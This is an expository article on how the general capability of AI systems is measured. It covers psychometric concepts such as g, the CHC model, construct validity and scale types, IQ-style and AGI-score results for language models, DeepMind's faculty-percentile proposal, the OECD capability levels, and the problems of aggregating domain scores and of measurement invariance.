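# Measuring the growth of general cognitive capability in AI systems: human psychometrics, algorithmic complexity and early warning

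## What it means to measure general capability

Measuring the general capability of AI systems means using one number, or a few, to describe how wide a range of mental work a system can do and how fast that range grows from one generation to the next. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems each marked right or wrong, that researchers use to compare AI models. Companies publish benchmark scores with nearly every new large language model (a system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text and, by now, much else), and forecasters use the scores to help predict future developments in AI.

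A score of 80% on a set of mathematics problems measures how well a model did on those problems. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, people who want a model to file their taxes care whether it can do mathematics, and the score matters to them only as a sign of that. Forecasters also want to know how broad a model's ability is across many fields and how quickly it is growing. They cannot observe either directly, so they have to infer both from scores. Psychometrics, the science of measuring people's mental attributes with tests, has practised this kind of inference longer than any other discipline.

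### The positive manifold and g

The founding result appeared in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), in which the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolboys on their standing in classics, French, English and mathematics, their musical ability, and how small a difference in pitch they could hear. For each pair of measures he computed a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when those who do well on one tend to do well on the other. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for classics and French. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations among different tests the positive manifold. Spearman's sample was tiny (his chief correlation rested on 22 boys), but the pattern has held up. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac,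 2024) puts the average correlation among a wide array of human cognitive tests at roughly 0.45 to 0.50.

Spearman proposed that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw, in different degrees, on one "common fundamental Function". In modern notation, suppose each boy has a single quantity *g*, and his standardised score on test *i* is λᵢ*g* plus something peculiar to that test. The correlation between tests *i* and *j* is then λᵢ × λⱼ. Dividing a third subject's correlation with classics by its correlation with English should therefore give the same ratio, whichever subject is chosen. In Spearman's table the ratio is 1.24 for French, 1.09 for mathematics, 1.22 for pitch and 1.24 for music. The ratios vary, but for so few boys they are close enough to make a single factor plausible.

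The general factor, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of what a set of test scores shares. It is a latent variable, which means that analysts infer it from several test scores and cannot observe it directly. Ilić and Gignac report that *g* explains 40 to 50% of the variance (the spread of scores among test-takers) in human samples. Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, gives a wider range of 30 to 70% for any one test.

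Narrower abilities account for part of the remainder. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone gave college students a broader set of tests than Spearman's and found seven separate factors, including word fluency, spatial visualisation and associative memory. Raymond Cattell and John Horn later separated fluid ability (solving unfamiliar problems) from crystallised ability (using what one has learned). John Carroll reanalysed 460 datasets from almost a century of research and in 1993 arranged the results in three layers. Psychologists merged his scheme with Cattell and Horn's into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC. The bottom layer contains about 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, which a test-taker uses to continue a series of numbers. Induction, quantitative reasoning and a few other narrow abilities make up fluid reasoning, one of the broad abilities in the middle layer, and *g* is at the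 top.

The number of broad abilities in CHC depends on the version. Kyllonen counts eight to ten, while Ilić and Gignac cite a 2018 revision with about sixteen. Kyllonen also reports criticisms that CHC includes too many abilities on too little evidence, and that *g* accounts for so much of the variation in test scores that separate scores for each ability are often unjustified. These criticisms also apply to using CHC as a checklist for AI.

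Psychologists also dispute what *g* is. Spearman and his followers hold that it is a real property of the mind that affects how well people do on every test. Two other theories treat it as only a summary of the correlations between tests. Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory explains these correlations by proposing that any two tests draw on some of the same elementary processes. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) proposes mutualism, in which abilities correlate because they help one another grow.

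Correlations alone cannot show whether *g* causes test scores or only summarises them. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, note that a mutualism model in which all abilities help each other equally implies the same pattern of covariance as a one-factor model with equal weights. They contrast a set of mediocre thermometers with an economic index. The thermometers agree because temperature causes all their readings, whereas the index summarises the performance of many companies without causing it. If *g* resembles the index, a rise in *g* means only that many scores have risen, and a forecaster has no reason to expect gains in abilities outside the test battery. A forecaster would have such a reason if *g* were a common cause, like temperature.

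### Reliability, validity and norms

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. At Spearman's school, one examination paper correlated with another in the same subject at 0.86 on average. Spearman noted that this figure concerned only the testing process and did not establish what kind of intelligence the papers tested. That is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A benchmark can be reliable without having construct validity. For example, if its questions and answers were in a model's training data (researchers call this contamination), the model may get the same high score every time by recalling the answers.

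*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how people can come to trust a test of something they cannot observe directly. Its example is the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and the height of a mercury column roughly agreed with their judgments. Then they found that observers agreed with each other about the column's height and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. Finally, a physical theory explained why mercury expands with heat. By then, touch was the inferior measure. Intelligence tests partly followed the same course. Alfred Binet's scale first gained acceptance because children's scores matched their teachers' judgments. But by 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called him stupid, a psychologist would look for what was distorting the teachers' view or holding back the child's work.

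On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct such as reasoning gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other constructs and to observable performance. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) recommends this approach for language models over two rivals. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that the ability exist inside the test-taker and produce the score, which is hard to establish for a language model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's account concentrates on whether the evidence supports a particular use of a score, and gives less help in working out what the ability is. Freiesleben would start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human abilities, since readers already understand "reasoning" in its human sense, but he allows that reasoning may occupy a different place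 among a model's abilities than among a person's. He adds that the approach is more practical for language models because researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model, whereas psychologists struggle to put the same people through dozens of tests.

Few benchmark makers have done this work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or gave none. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Rankings correlated about as strongly between capability benchmarks with different labels as between those with the same label. If the labels were accurate, two reasoning benchmarks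 should agree more with each other than with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. One score from BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

The capability result could mean that the benchmarks fail to isolate the abilities in their titles, or that the abilities really do rise and fall together from model to model, as we would expect if there were a general factor. Correlations between rankings do not distinguish these explanations. Desai and colleagues also found cases in which benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject. This weakens the hope, raised in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that many flawed measurements of mathematical reasoning will together give a good estimate by the law of large numbers. Averaging removes only errors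 that are independent of one another, so any error the benchmarks share would remain.

Even a valid test needs a way to turn a result such as 31 correct answers out of 40 into a statement about ability. Human tests usually do this by comparing the test-taker with other people. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003) describes this use of scale scores. A norm-referenced score shows where a test-taker falls in the distribution of a human reference sample. IQ, for example, sets the sample's average to 100 and one standard deviation to 15 points, so 130 is above about 98% of the sample. The size of an IQ point therefore depends on how much people differ, and a different sample would give a different score for the same answers. Giving a machine an IQ also assumes measurement invariance, which means that equal ability gives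 equal expected scores in every group tested.

### What the numbers on a scale permit

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by which operations on their numbers are legitimate. His paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) describes four types, three of which matter here: ordinal, interval and ratio scales.

An ordinal scale gives only order. Stevens's example was the hardness of minerals, but temperature also works. Someone who sorts days by feel into cold, cool, warm and hot has an ordinal scale, and can number them 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 30, 400, since both keep the same order. On an interval scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere. Celsius is an interval scale, so the step from 10° to 20° equals the step from 20° to 30°. But its zero is a convention, so 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. Converting the two temperatures to Fahrenheit gives 68° and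 50°, which have a different ratio. A ratio scale, such as absolute temperature in kelvins, also has a true zero, and "twice as much" is meaningful only on a scale of this kind.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal but added that they "try to approximate interval scales". Statisticians have attacked his scheme, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. The study of AI progress needs only one modest part of the scheme. Anyone who draws a conclusion that would change if the scale were stretched without changing the order of the scores needs a reason for preferring one version of the scale over another.

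Psychometric scales take both their content and their units from people. A second tradition tries to base the test on mathematics instead, by measuring how well a system finds short descriptions of data. The sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 could come from an intelligence test. A person who continues it with 21 has in effect replaced the list with a rule, "add the last two numbers", which would generate a thousand more terms without getting any longer. A string of coin tosses usually can't be shortened this way. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen reference machine, which gives an exact definition of how short its description can be. Difficulty then depends on the data and the reference machine rather than on a sample of human test-takers, which is attractive for testing systems that may not resemble people or may surpass them.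 Advocates of this approach still have to argue that skill at finding short descriptions amounts to general capability, just as the makers of IQ tests had to argue for their own measure.

### Ranking, breadth and rate of growth

A measure of progress might rank models, estimate how broad each model's capabilities are, or estimate how fast capability is growing. People often draw all three from a single chart, though the data must meet stricter requirements to show breadth than to rank models, and stricter ones still to show a rate of growth.

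Ranking models requires only an ordinal scale and models that have taken comparable tests. When model A leads on coding and model B on law, someone must also decide how much each test counts. That decision matters less when scores on all the tests are strongly and positively correlated, a pattern called a strong positive manifold, because most reasonable weightings produce nearly the same order.

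A ranking on a single scale is not enough to measure breadth. Two models can have the same average score even if one does moderately well at everything and the other excels at mathematics but fails at memory. Distinguishing them requires a cognitive profile, which is a set of separate scores, one for each ability. The tests used to build it must measure different abilities, cover the ones that matter, and share a common scale so that 70% on memory can be compared with 70% on mathematics. The finding of Desai and colleagues is most damaging here, because benchmarks that do not separate reasoning from knowledge are a poor basis for a profile.

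*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) stresses that in psychology, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities and not simply to the number of abilities. Ilić and Gignac note that the general factor appears among people of low ability as well as high. A general factor across a hundred models therefore describes how those models differ from one another. A hundred weak models could show one if the stronger ones were stronger at everything, even though none of them would be broadly capable in the sense that worries forecasters.

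Measuring a rate of growth also requires equal units. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 80% and 95% on the same benchmark. The yearly gain halves in percentage points, from 30 to 15, but rises in log-odds, from 1.39 to 1.56. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Similar scales are common in item response theory, a family of models that estimate test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together. Both scales rank the models in the same order, but progress slows on one and speeds up on the other, and the raw results give no reason to prefer either scale.

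The scale must also remain comparable over the whole period of growth being measured. Benchmarks saturate when top models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Krakauer observes that this happens within months, whereas human test batteries last for decades. He also notes that the early benchmarks in his data lack scores for late models, while the late benchmarks did not yet exist for early ones. Estimating a growth rate over several years therefore requires linking tests that few models have taken in common.

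## Scoring AI systems against human norms

The simplest way to put a machine's ability in human terms is to give it a test written for people and convert the result, usually to an IQ, using tables made from people's scores. An IQ of 136 is a rank among people, though readers tend to take it as an amount of intelligence. The steps used to produce it also limit what it can mean for a language model.

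### From raw score to IQ

Suppose a publisher has given a 40-question test to a norm sample of 1,000 adults. A new test-taker gets 36 questions right, which is more than 992 of the 1,000 managed. The publisher first records the rank, 99.2%. It then finds the normal deviate z, the point on a standard bell curve with 99.2% of the area below it, which is 2.4. Last, it puts z on the IQ scale, with its mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15:

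IQ = 100 + 15z = 100 + 15 × 2.4 = 136

An IQ of 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, since (136 − 100) / 15 = 2.4. This is about the 99th percentile, and roughly one person in 120 scores that high.

The 36 correct answers affect the IQ score only through the test-taker's rank. If the publisher swapped ten hard questions for easy ones, everyone's raw score would rise, but the test-taker's IQ would barely change. Moving from 100 to 115 means overtaking 34% of the population, while moving from 136 to 151 means overtaking less than 1%. About one person in 2,300 scores 150 or more, so a sample of 1,000 will probably contain nobody at that level, and the publisher must either assume that the bell curve keeps its shape or end the table. Few people score that high, so this matters mainly for AI models that improve every few months, whose scores become guesswork as they pass the human range.

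### Language models on the Wechsler test

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is an IQ test that psychologists administer in person and score against norms for each age group. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave parts of its fourth edition to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They turned the questions into written prompts, two clinical psychologists marked the answers, and the team applied the norms for people aged 25 to 29. The models are long out of date, so the scores are now history. Six of the ten could read images as well as text and took all three parts:

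| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini Goldfish | 141 | 145 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Verbal comprehension covers vocabulary, general knowledge, common sense and explaining how two things are alike. Eight of the ten models scored at or above the 98th percentile on it. Perceptual reasoning consists of visual puzzles, such as choosing the picture that completes a pattern. Five of the six models tested on it scored below the first percentile.

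None of the ten models received an overall IQ. A full-scale Wechsler IQ requires the processing-speed tests, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues saw no way to give these to a model while following the procedure behind the norms. They also had to use a permitted substitute for a test in which people arrange physical blocks. The tests they kept also differed from the human versions. In the digit-span test, an examiner reads out a string of digits, and the person must remember and repeat them. For a model, the digits stay in the prompt while it answers, an advantage that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge. Nine of the ten models got the top score on this test.

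The 64-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verbal and perceptual scores would be very rare in a person. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 15 and correlate at r, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2(1 − r)). Human cognitive tests correlate at about 0.5, so the difference also has a standard deviation of 15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap is therefore 4.3 standard deviations, and if the differences follow a bell curve, about one person in 100,000 would have a gap that large in the same direction. Among the models that scored highly on the verbal part, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the smallest gap, while GPT-4 Turbo's was 86 points.

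Researchers call such a profile jagged, meaning that ability is very uneven across domains by human standards. Ability can also be jagged within a single domain. Google's small Gemini Nano got the highest possible score on general knowledge and the lowest on explaining how two things are alike, though both tests belong to verbal comprehension. Because of the positive manifold, a clinician who sees a high vocabulary score can guess that the rest of a person's profile will be good, but the same guess about GPT-4 Turbo would have been badly wrong.

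Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also report that older and smaller models consistently did worse, and take this as a sign of real advances in ability. Gemini Nano fits that pattern, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had a verbal score of 143, seven points above its successor, GPT-4 Turbo.

### IQ scores on the web

Most of the IQs that people quote for newer models come from TrackingAI, a website that regularly gives IQ tests to AI systems. It uses a timed set of reasoning puzzles that the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the high-IQ society, offers free online, and an offline set that is not on the public web. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, TrackingAI has the model explain each choice in two to five sentences, repeats the question up to ten times if the model refuses, and scores the most recent successful answer.

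OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test in 2025, and the company's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150 in 2026. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* equated the score of 150 with scoring higher than 99.96% of all human beings. That percentage comes from the bell curve for IQ scores, not from a count of people who scored lower than GPT-5.4 Pro.

Scores on the offline set give some idea of how far to trust those on the public one. According to CryptoSlate, GPT-4o scored 95 on the public test, a little below the human average, and 64 offline, which is 2.4 standard deviations below average and at about the first percentile. Contamination of the public test could account for the gap, but so could harder puzzles or rougher norms in the offline set, and we can't tell which from two total scores. By July 2026, TrackingAI listed GPT-5.6 at 136 on the offline set. Public exposure of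 the puzzles would explain that score much less well than it would explain o3's.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 136 for verbal comprehension in 2024, o3 scored 136 on the public puzzles in 2025, and GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline puzzles in 2026, but nobody who has used all three models would call them equally capable. A single IQ is useful for a person because a score of 136 on one good test is decent evidence of how they would do on others, whereas each model's 136 describes only the test it took.

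Ryan Shea's "AI IQ" of May 2026 departs further from the original procedure. It converts results on 12 AI benchmarks into an IQ, although no human norms exist for those benchmarks. Without a norm sample there is no rank and therefore no normal deviate, so the designer of the scale has to decide which benchmark scores count as 100 and 130. If one designer sets 60% on a mathematics benchmark equal to an IQ of 120 and another sets it equal to 135, no data about people can show which is right. Collecting norms would not always help. On a benchmark of research mathematics, nearly every adult would score zero, leaving no spread of scores to rank anyone against. Such a scale can still rank models, but the designer chooses which human IQ each score represents.

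### An AGI score in ten domains

The Wechsler results suggest that a profile is more informative than a total. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) reports both. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. Its list of abilities comes from CHC theory, which co-author Kevin McGrew helped to develop. Each of the ten broad domains is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

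| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
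| Long-term memory storage | Recall a film that the user showed last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Although this score has its origins in human testing, it is not norm-referenced. Models earn points by clearing pass marks. For the two points in common sense, a model must exceed 85% on a benchmark of everyday physical situations and 80% on one of moral judgments. For science, it needs the top grade in American Advanced Placement exams for secondary-school students. One subject earns one point and two subjects earn both, so a model can fail biology and still earn both points by passing physics and chemistry.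 A grade of four out of six on the essay section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, earns all three points for writing. Human ranks appear only occasionally, as in the remark that the top Advanced Placement grade often corresponds to the 80th percentile of those who sit the exam. GPT-5's 57% is therefore its share of the available points, not the percentage of adults it outperforms or a measure of its intelligence relative to an adult's.

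Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately specify tasks rather than a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. They accept that graders may reach different totals. Specifying tasks protects the score against saturation and contamination better than a public list of questions would, but it also makes small differences hard to interpret, since a new total might reflect a stricter grader or a newer test.

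The rise from 27 to 57 is hard to interpret as a doubling of general ability, because 12 of the 30 points gained come from processing images and sound. Vision and hearing account for ten of these, and the visual and cross-modal working memory tasks account for the other two. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues graded could not process images or sound. Adding these abilities is progress, but of a different kind from the gain in reasoning, which went from zero to seven. The score is also capped in each domain. GPT-5 already has the full ten points in mathematics, so a successor that proved important new theorems would score no higher there.

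Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and retain it for days. A language model's knowledge is mostly fixed when its training ends. Users work around this by pasting documents or codebases into the prompt, or by connecting the model to a tool that searches stored text. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strong ability compensates for a weak one. They argue that long prompts are expensive and fail on work that builds up over days or weeks, and that retrieving text from a database is no substitute for learning from experience. They would look instead for something like a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

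Whether a zero for memory is fair depends on whether one is grading the model or the whole product. An employer may not care that someone has a poor memory if they write everything in a notebook. Similarly, if a model can use stored files to resume last week's project where it left off, the zero is accurate for the model but not for the product. If it can't, the zero is a useful warning that the model's fluency in a single conversation will not carry over to later ones.

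Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year of publication. In August 2026, their project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, with none for a 2026 model. Two scores, both graded by the people who designed the scale, are weak evidence of a trend.

### Percentiles for each faculty

In March 2026, a group at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that would compare models with people much more strictly. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier efforts, including the AGI score, do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their framework lists ten faculties, eight of which are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and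 executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these eight.

Burnell and colleagues' list overlaps less with the CHC-based list than one might expect, given that both draw on long traditions of research into the human mind. It has no separate categories for mathematics and literacy, which make up a fifth of the AGI score, but adds categories for attention, metacognition and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues treat understanding other people's mental states as part of reasoning and give it two points out of 100, while social cognition is one of ten faculties in the second list. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list because it depends partly on hardware and networks, though they would measure it alongside every faculty.

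The protocol has three stages. First, evaluators give the system many tasks for each of the ten faculties. The tasks should be held out (unpublished), and an independent party should check them. They should vary in difficulty and format so that a model cannot score well just by being good at multiple choice. Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Third, evaluators calculate the percentage of this sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

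This would be easier to interpret than the AGI score. A memory percentile of 30 means that the system does better than 30% of educated adults on those tasks, regardless of where the pass mark is set. Restricting the sample does shift every percentile. If people with more schooling score higher, a system that beats half of all adults will beat fewer than half of those who finished school. Percentiles, like IQs, also can't measure ability beyond the top of the sample. Burnell and colleagues say that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

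Burnell and colleagues also describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. This understates the result, because few people are above the median on everything. Suppose each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5 across people, as in the Wechsler example. Each score can then be treated as the sum of a part that all ten faculties share and a part of its own, with equal spread. A person is above the median on all ten only if the shared part outweighs the largest of the ten separate shortfalls. The chance of this is 1 in 11, because the shared part must be the largest of eleven independent quantities that follow the same bell curve. About 91% of the people in the sample would therefore fail a test that this system passed. A system with just one faculty at the 45th percentile would join most people in the group that Burnell and colleagues describe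 as having significant cognitive weaknesses.

The two groups also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system accomplishes, not how. They would test the whole system, including built-in tools and the harness, the software that manages a model's prompts, memory and tools. Under this rule, a working file of notes could count as memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would consider it a contortion. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is a bit like concluding that people become more intelligent when given a calculator, and that a system that can search the internet is no longer taking a test of historical memory. They would decide about tools case by case and give the human sample the same ones.

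The profiles in their paper show three imaginary systems, and the human scores in the charts are imaginary too. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient for the job, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google DeepMind ran a contest with the data-science platform Kaggle to fill these gaps and another in executive functions. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it on 17 March in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, and entrants had until 16 April to design tests for the five faculties. The prizes totalled $200,000, with two $10,000 prizes for each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000.

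Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won one of the prizes for executive functions. One of its two designers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes halfway through. A model from Anthropic's small Claude Haiku line spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. The battle games are simplified Pokémon fights in which the player must discover which creature beats which. Some models did poorly at these games, though all five human testers found them quite trivial.

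Such failures are informative, and they look like the inflexibility that the faculty's name suggests. But five testers are too few to supply percentiles, because each tester a system beat would raise its percentile by 20 points, and nobody chose the five to represent educated adults. The designer adds that a model's score also depends on how well the prompt brings out its ability, and that little evidence yet connects such tests with performance at real work.

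Another entry, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), tested metacognition in seven models with 100 items and three runs each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.58, and the open model Gemma-3-27B lowest, at 0.30. To place 0.58 on the human distribution, a representative group of people would have to take the same items. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on a site for people who build software without programming, says the contest results came out on 1 June. It reports a grand prize for GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and complaints that an AI produced another winning entry. The piece bases that charge on an online discussion, so it is weak evidence about the entry's quality. The contest was for tests, and no measured profile across all ten faculties seems to have come out of it yet.

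### Described levels

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses written descriptions of capability rather than percentiles or points. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in beta, cover nine domains: language, creativity, problem solving, social skills, metacognition, memory, vision, object handling and robotic intelligence. Experts defined five levels for each domain and described what a system at each level can do. In language, a level 1 system matches keywords in one language. A level 3 system reliably interprets and produces meaning, with some problem solving and social reasoning. A level 5 system handles tone and humour and learns continuously.

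"Level 3 in language" is more useful than "84th percentile" to readers who must act on a rating, because it comes with a description of what the system does. The indicators also need no norm sample, and they include physical skills that the other two frameworks omit or cover only lightly. However, they depend on expert judgment about which abilities belong together at one level. Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen, who wrote the problem-solving scale, put language models at level 3 for handling problems in everyday language but nearer level 1 for the kinds of problems they could solve reliably. ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO have little in common, but both were at level 2 on social interaction because each level averages over several dimensions. ChatGPT had a strong social memory but no body, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at social problem solving.

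The ratings describe models of the GPT-4o generation and need updating. Each level also covers a wide range, so a system can improve for a long time without moving up. Because the levels are ordinal, they are better for describing what changed between two editions than for measuring how fast it changed.

### Combining the domains

Anyone who wants one number from a profile must choose a rule for combining its parts. Take an invented system that scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the sum divided by ten, is 81, which looks like a system close to the goal. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. The minimum is simply the lowest score, also zero. The two zeros mean different things, as becomes clear when the weak domain improves slightly:

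| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 81.1 | 57.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 82 | 72.2 | 10 |

With ten points in the weak domain, the system is nearly complete under the first rule, fairly good under the second and very poor under the third. Raising the score in that domain from zero to one adds 0.1 points to the arithmetic mean and 57 points to the geometric mean. A forecaster tracking the geometric mean would therefore see a huge jump in capability when the system's memory had barely improved.

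The choice of aggregate also determines whether the overall score rises from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The arithmetic mean of the ten domains more than doubles, from 27 to 57. The geometric mean and the minimum are zero for both models, because neither could store long-term memories. If GPT-5 had earned one of the ten points for storage, its arithmetic mean would have been 58, its geometric mean about 49 and its minimum 10.

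The choice between the rules should depend on how far one ability can stand in for another. The arithmetic mean assumes abilities are fully interchangeable, so ten points of speed make up for ten points of memory. The minimum assumes that no strength ever makes up for a weakness. The geometric mean lies in between and penalises a weak domain more heavily the weaker it is. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which is an argument for something close to the minimum, yet they add up the points. They acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the profile along with the total. However, their own account of contortions is evidence against the minimum, because long prompts do replace some of the missing memory, inefficiently and up to a point. Burnell and colleagues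 propose no total, but their requirement that a system pass the median on every faculty works like a minimum.

Weighting the domains equally is a separate choice. Hendrycks and colleagues defend it as a way to favour breadth, but concede that other weightings could be reasonable. Modest changes to the weights don't change the overall score much. Older versions of CHC treat the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one broad ability, and merging the two domains would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. Doubling the weight of storage would instead lower it to 52%. The weights given to narrower abilities are odder. Planning, for example, is worth one point, the same as moving a pointer quickly.

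These scores can also fail to reflect how dangerous a system is. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids or banks. Neither needs musical judgment or quick reactions to a tone, so a system could become dangerous while its lowest domain score stayed at zero and its average rose by a few points. Better mathematics or coding could also make a system dangerous without raising its score, if it already had full marks in that domain. Adjusting the weights would not solve this for every threat at once, since a cyberattack and a pandemic pathogen draw on different abilities.

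## Whether a test measures the same thing in people and in models

If a person and a model both have an IQ of 136, they did equally well on a set of questions. Their scores show equal ability only if measurement invariance holds, meaning that the questions work the same way for both. Psychologists worry about this when they translate a test into another language or give teenagers a test written for adults. Language models differ far more than teenagers do from the people whose scores were used to set the test's norms.

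### Invariance and how an item can break it

Let θ be the ability that a test should measure, X the score on one item, and G the test-taker's group. The test is invariant between groups if, for every item and every level of ability,

P(X = x | θ, G) = P(X = x | θ)

The formula means that once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing their group does not improve our prediction of the score. The groups may have different average scores because one may be more able, but a person and a model of equal ability must have the same chance of answering each question correctly. The formula also assumes some agreement about what θ is, which Bean and colleagues' review found that many benchmarks lack.

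Psychometricians call a breach of this rule in a single item differential item functioning, or DIF. In the simplest model of item response theory, the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)), where b is the item's difficulty and θ is the test-taker's ability. Suppose a reasoning question mentions an obscure treaty and is easier for anyone who knows the treaty. Its difficulty might be 1 for people and −1 for models, whose training text covers more history than most people read. At θ = 0, a person then has a 27% chance of answering correctly and a model 73%.

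To find such items, analysts match test-takers from the two groups on total score and compare their success on one item at a time. If 60% of the people who scored 30 out of 40 got question 12 right, but 95% of the models with that score did, question 12 is suspect. This method can't detect a bias that all the items share. If every item is two units easier for models, the results are the same as if the models' ability were two units higher, because θ − (b − 2) equals (θ + 2) − b. Analysts therefore need some items they already have reason to think are fair to both groups, and it is hard to name one for people and language models. Models are also harder to sample than people, because fifty models may be variants of half a dozen, all trained on much the same text, rather than fifty separate cases.

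### Digit span

People who can repeat a longer string of digits tend to do better on other mental tests too. If working-memory and perceptual scores correlate at 0.5, our best guess for someone with a working-memory score of 150 is a perceptual score of 125. GPT-4 Turbo had a working-memory score of 150 but a perceptual score of 50.

A system could really have a superb memory and terrible perception, so that mismatch does not prove that invariance fails. How each test-taker does the task is better evidence. Most people can hold only about seven digits in mind, whereas a model can copy the digits from its prompt. The longest string a model can manage depends mostly on how much text fits in its input, and doubling that limit need not improve anything else the model does.

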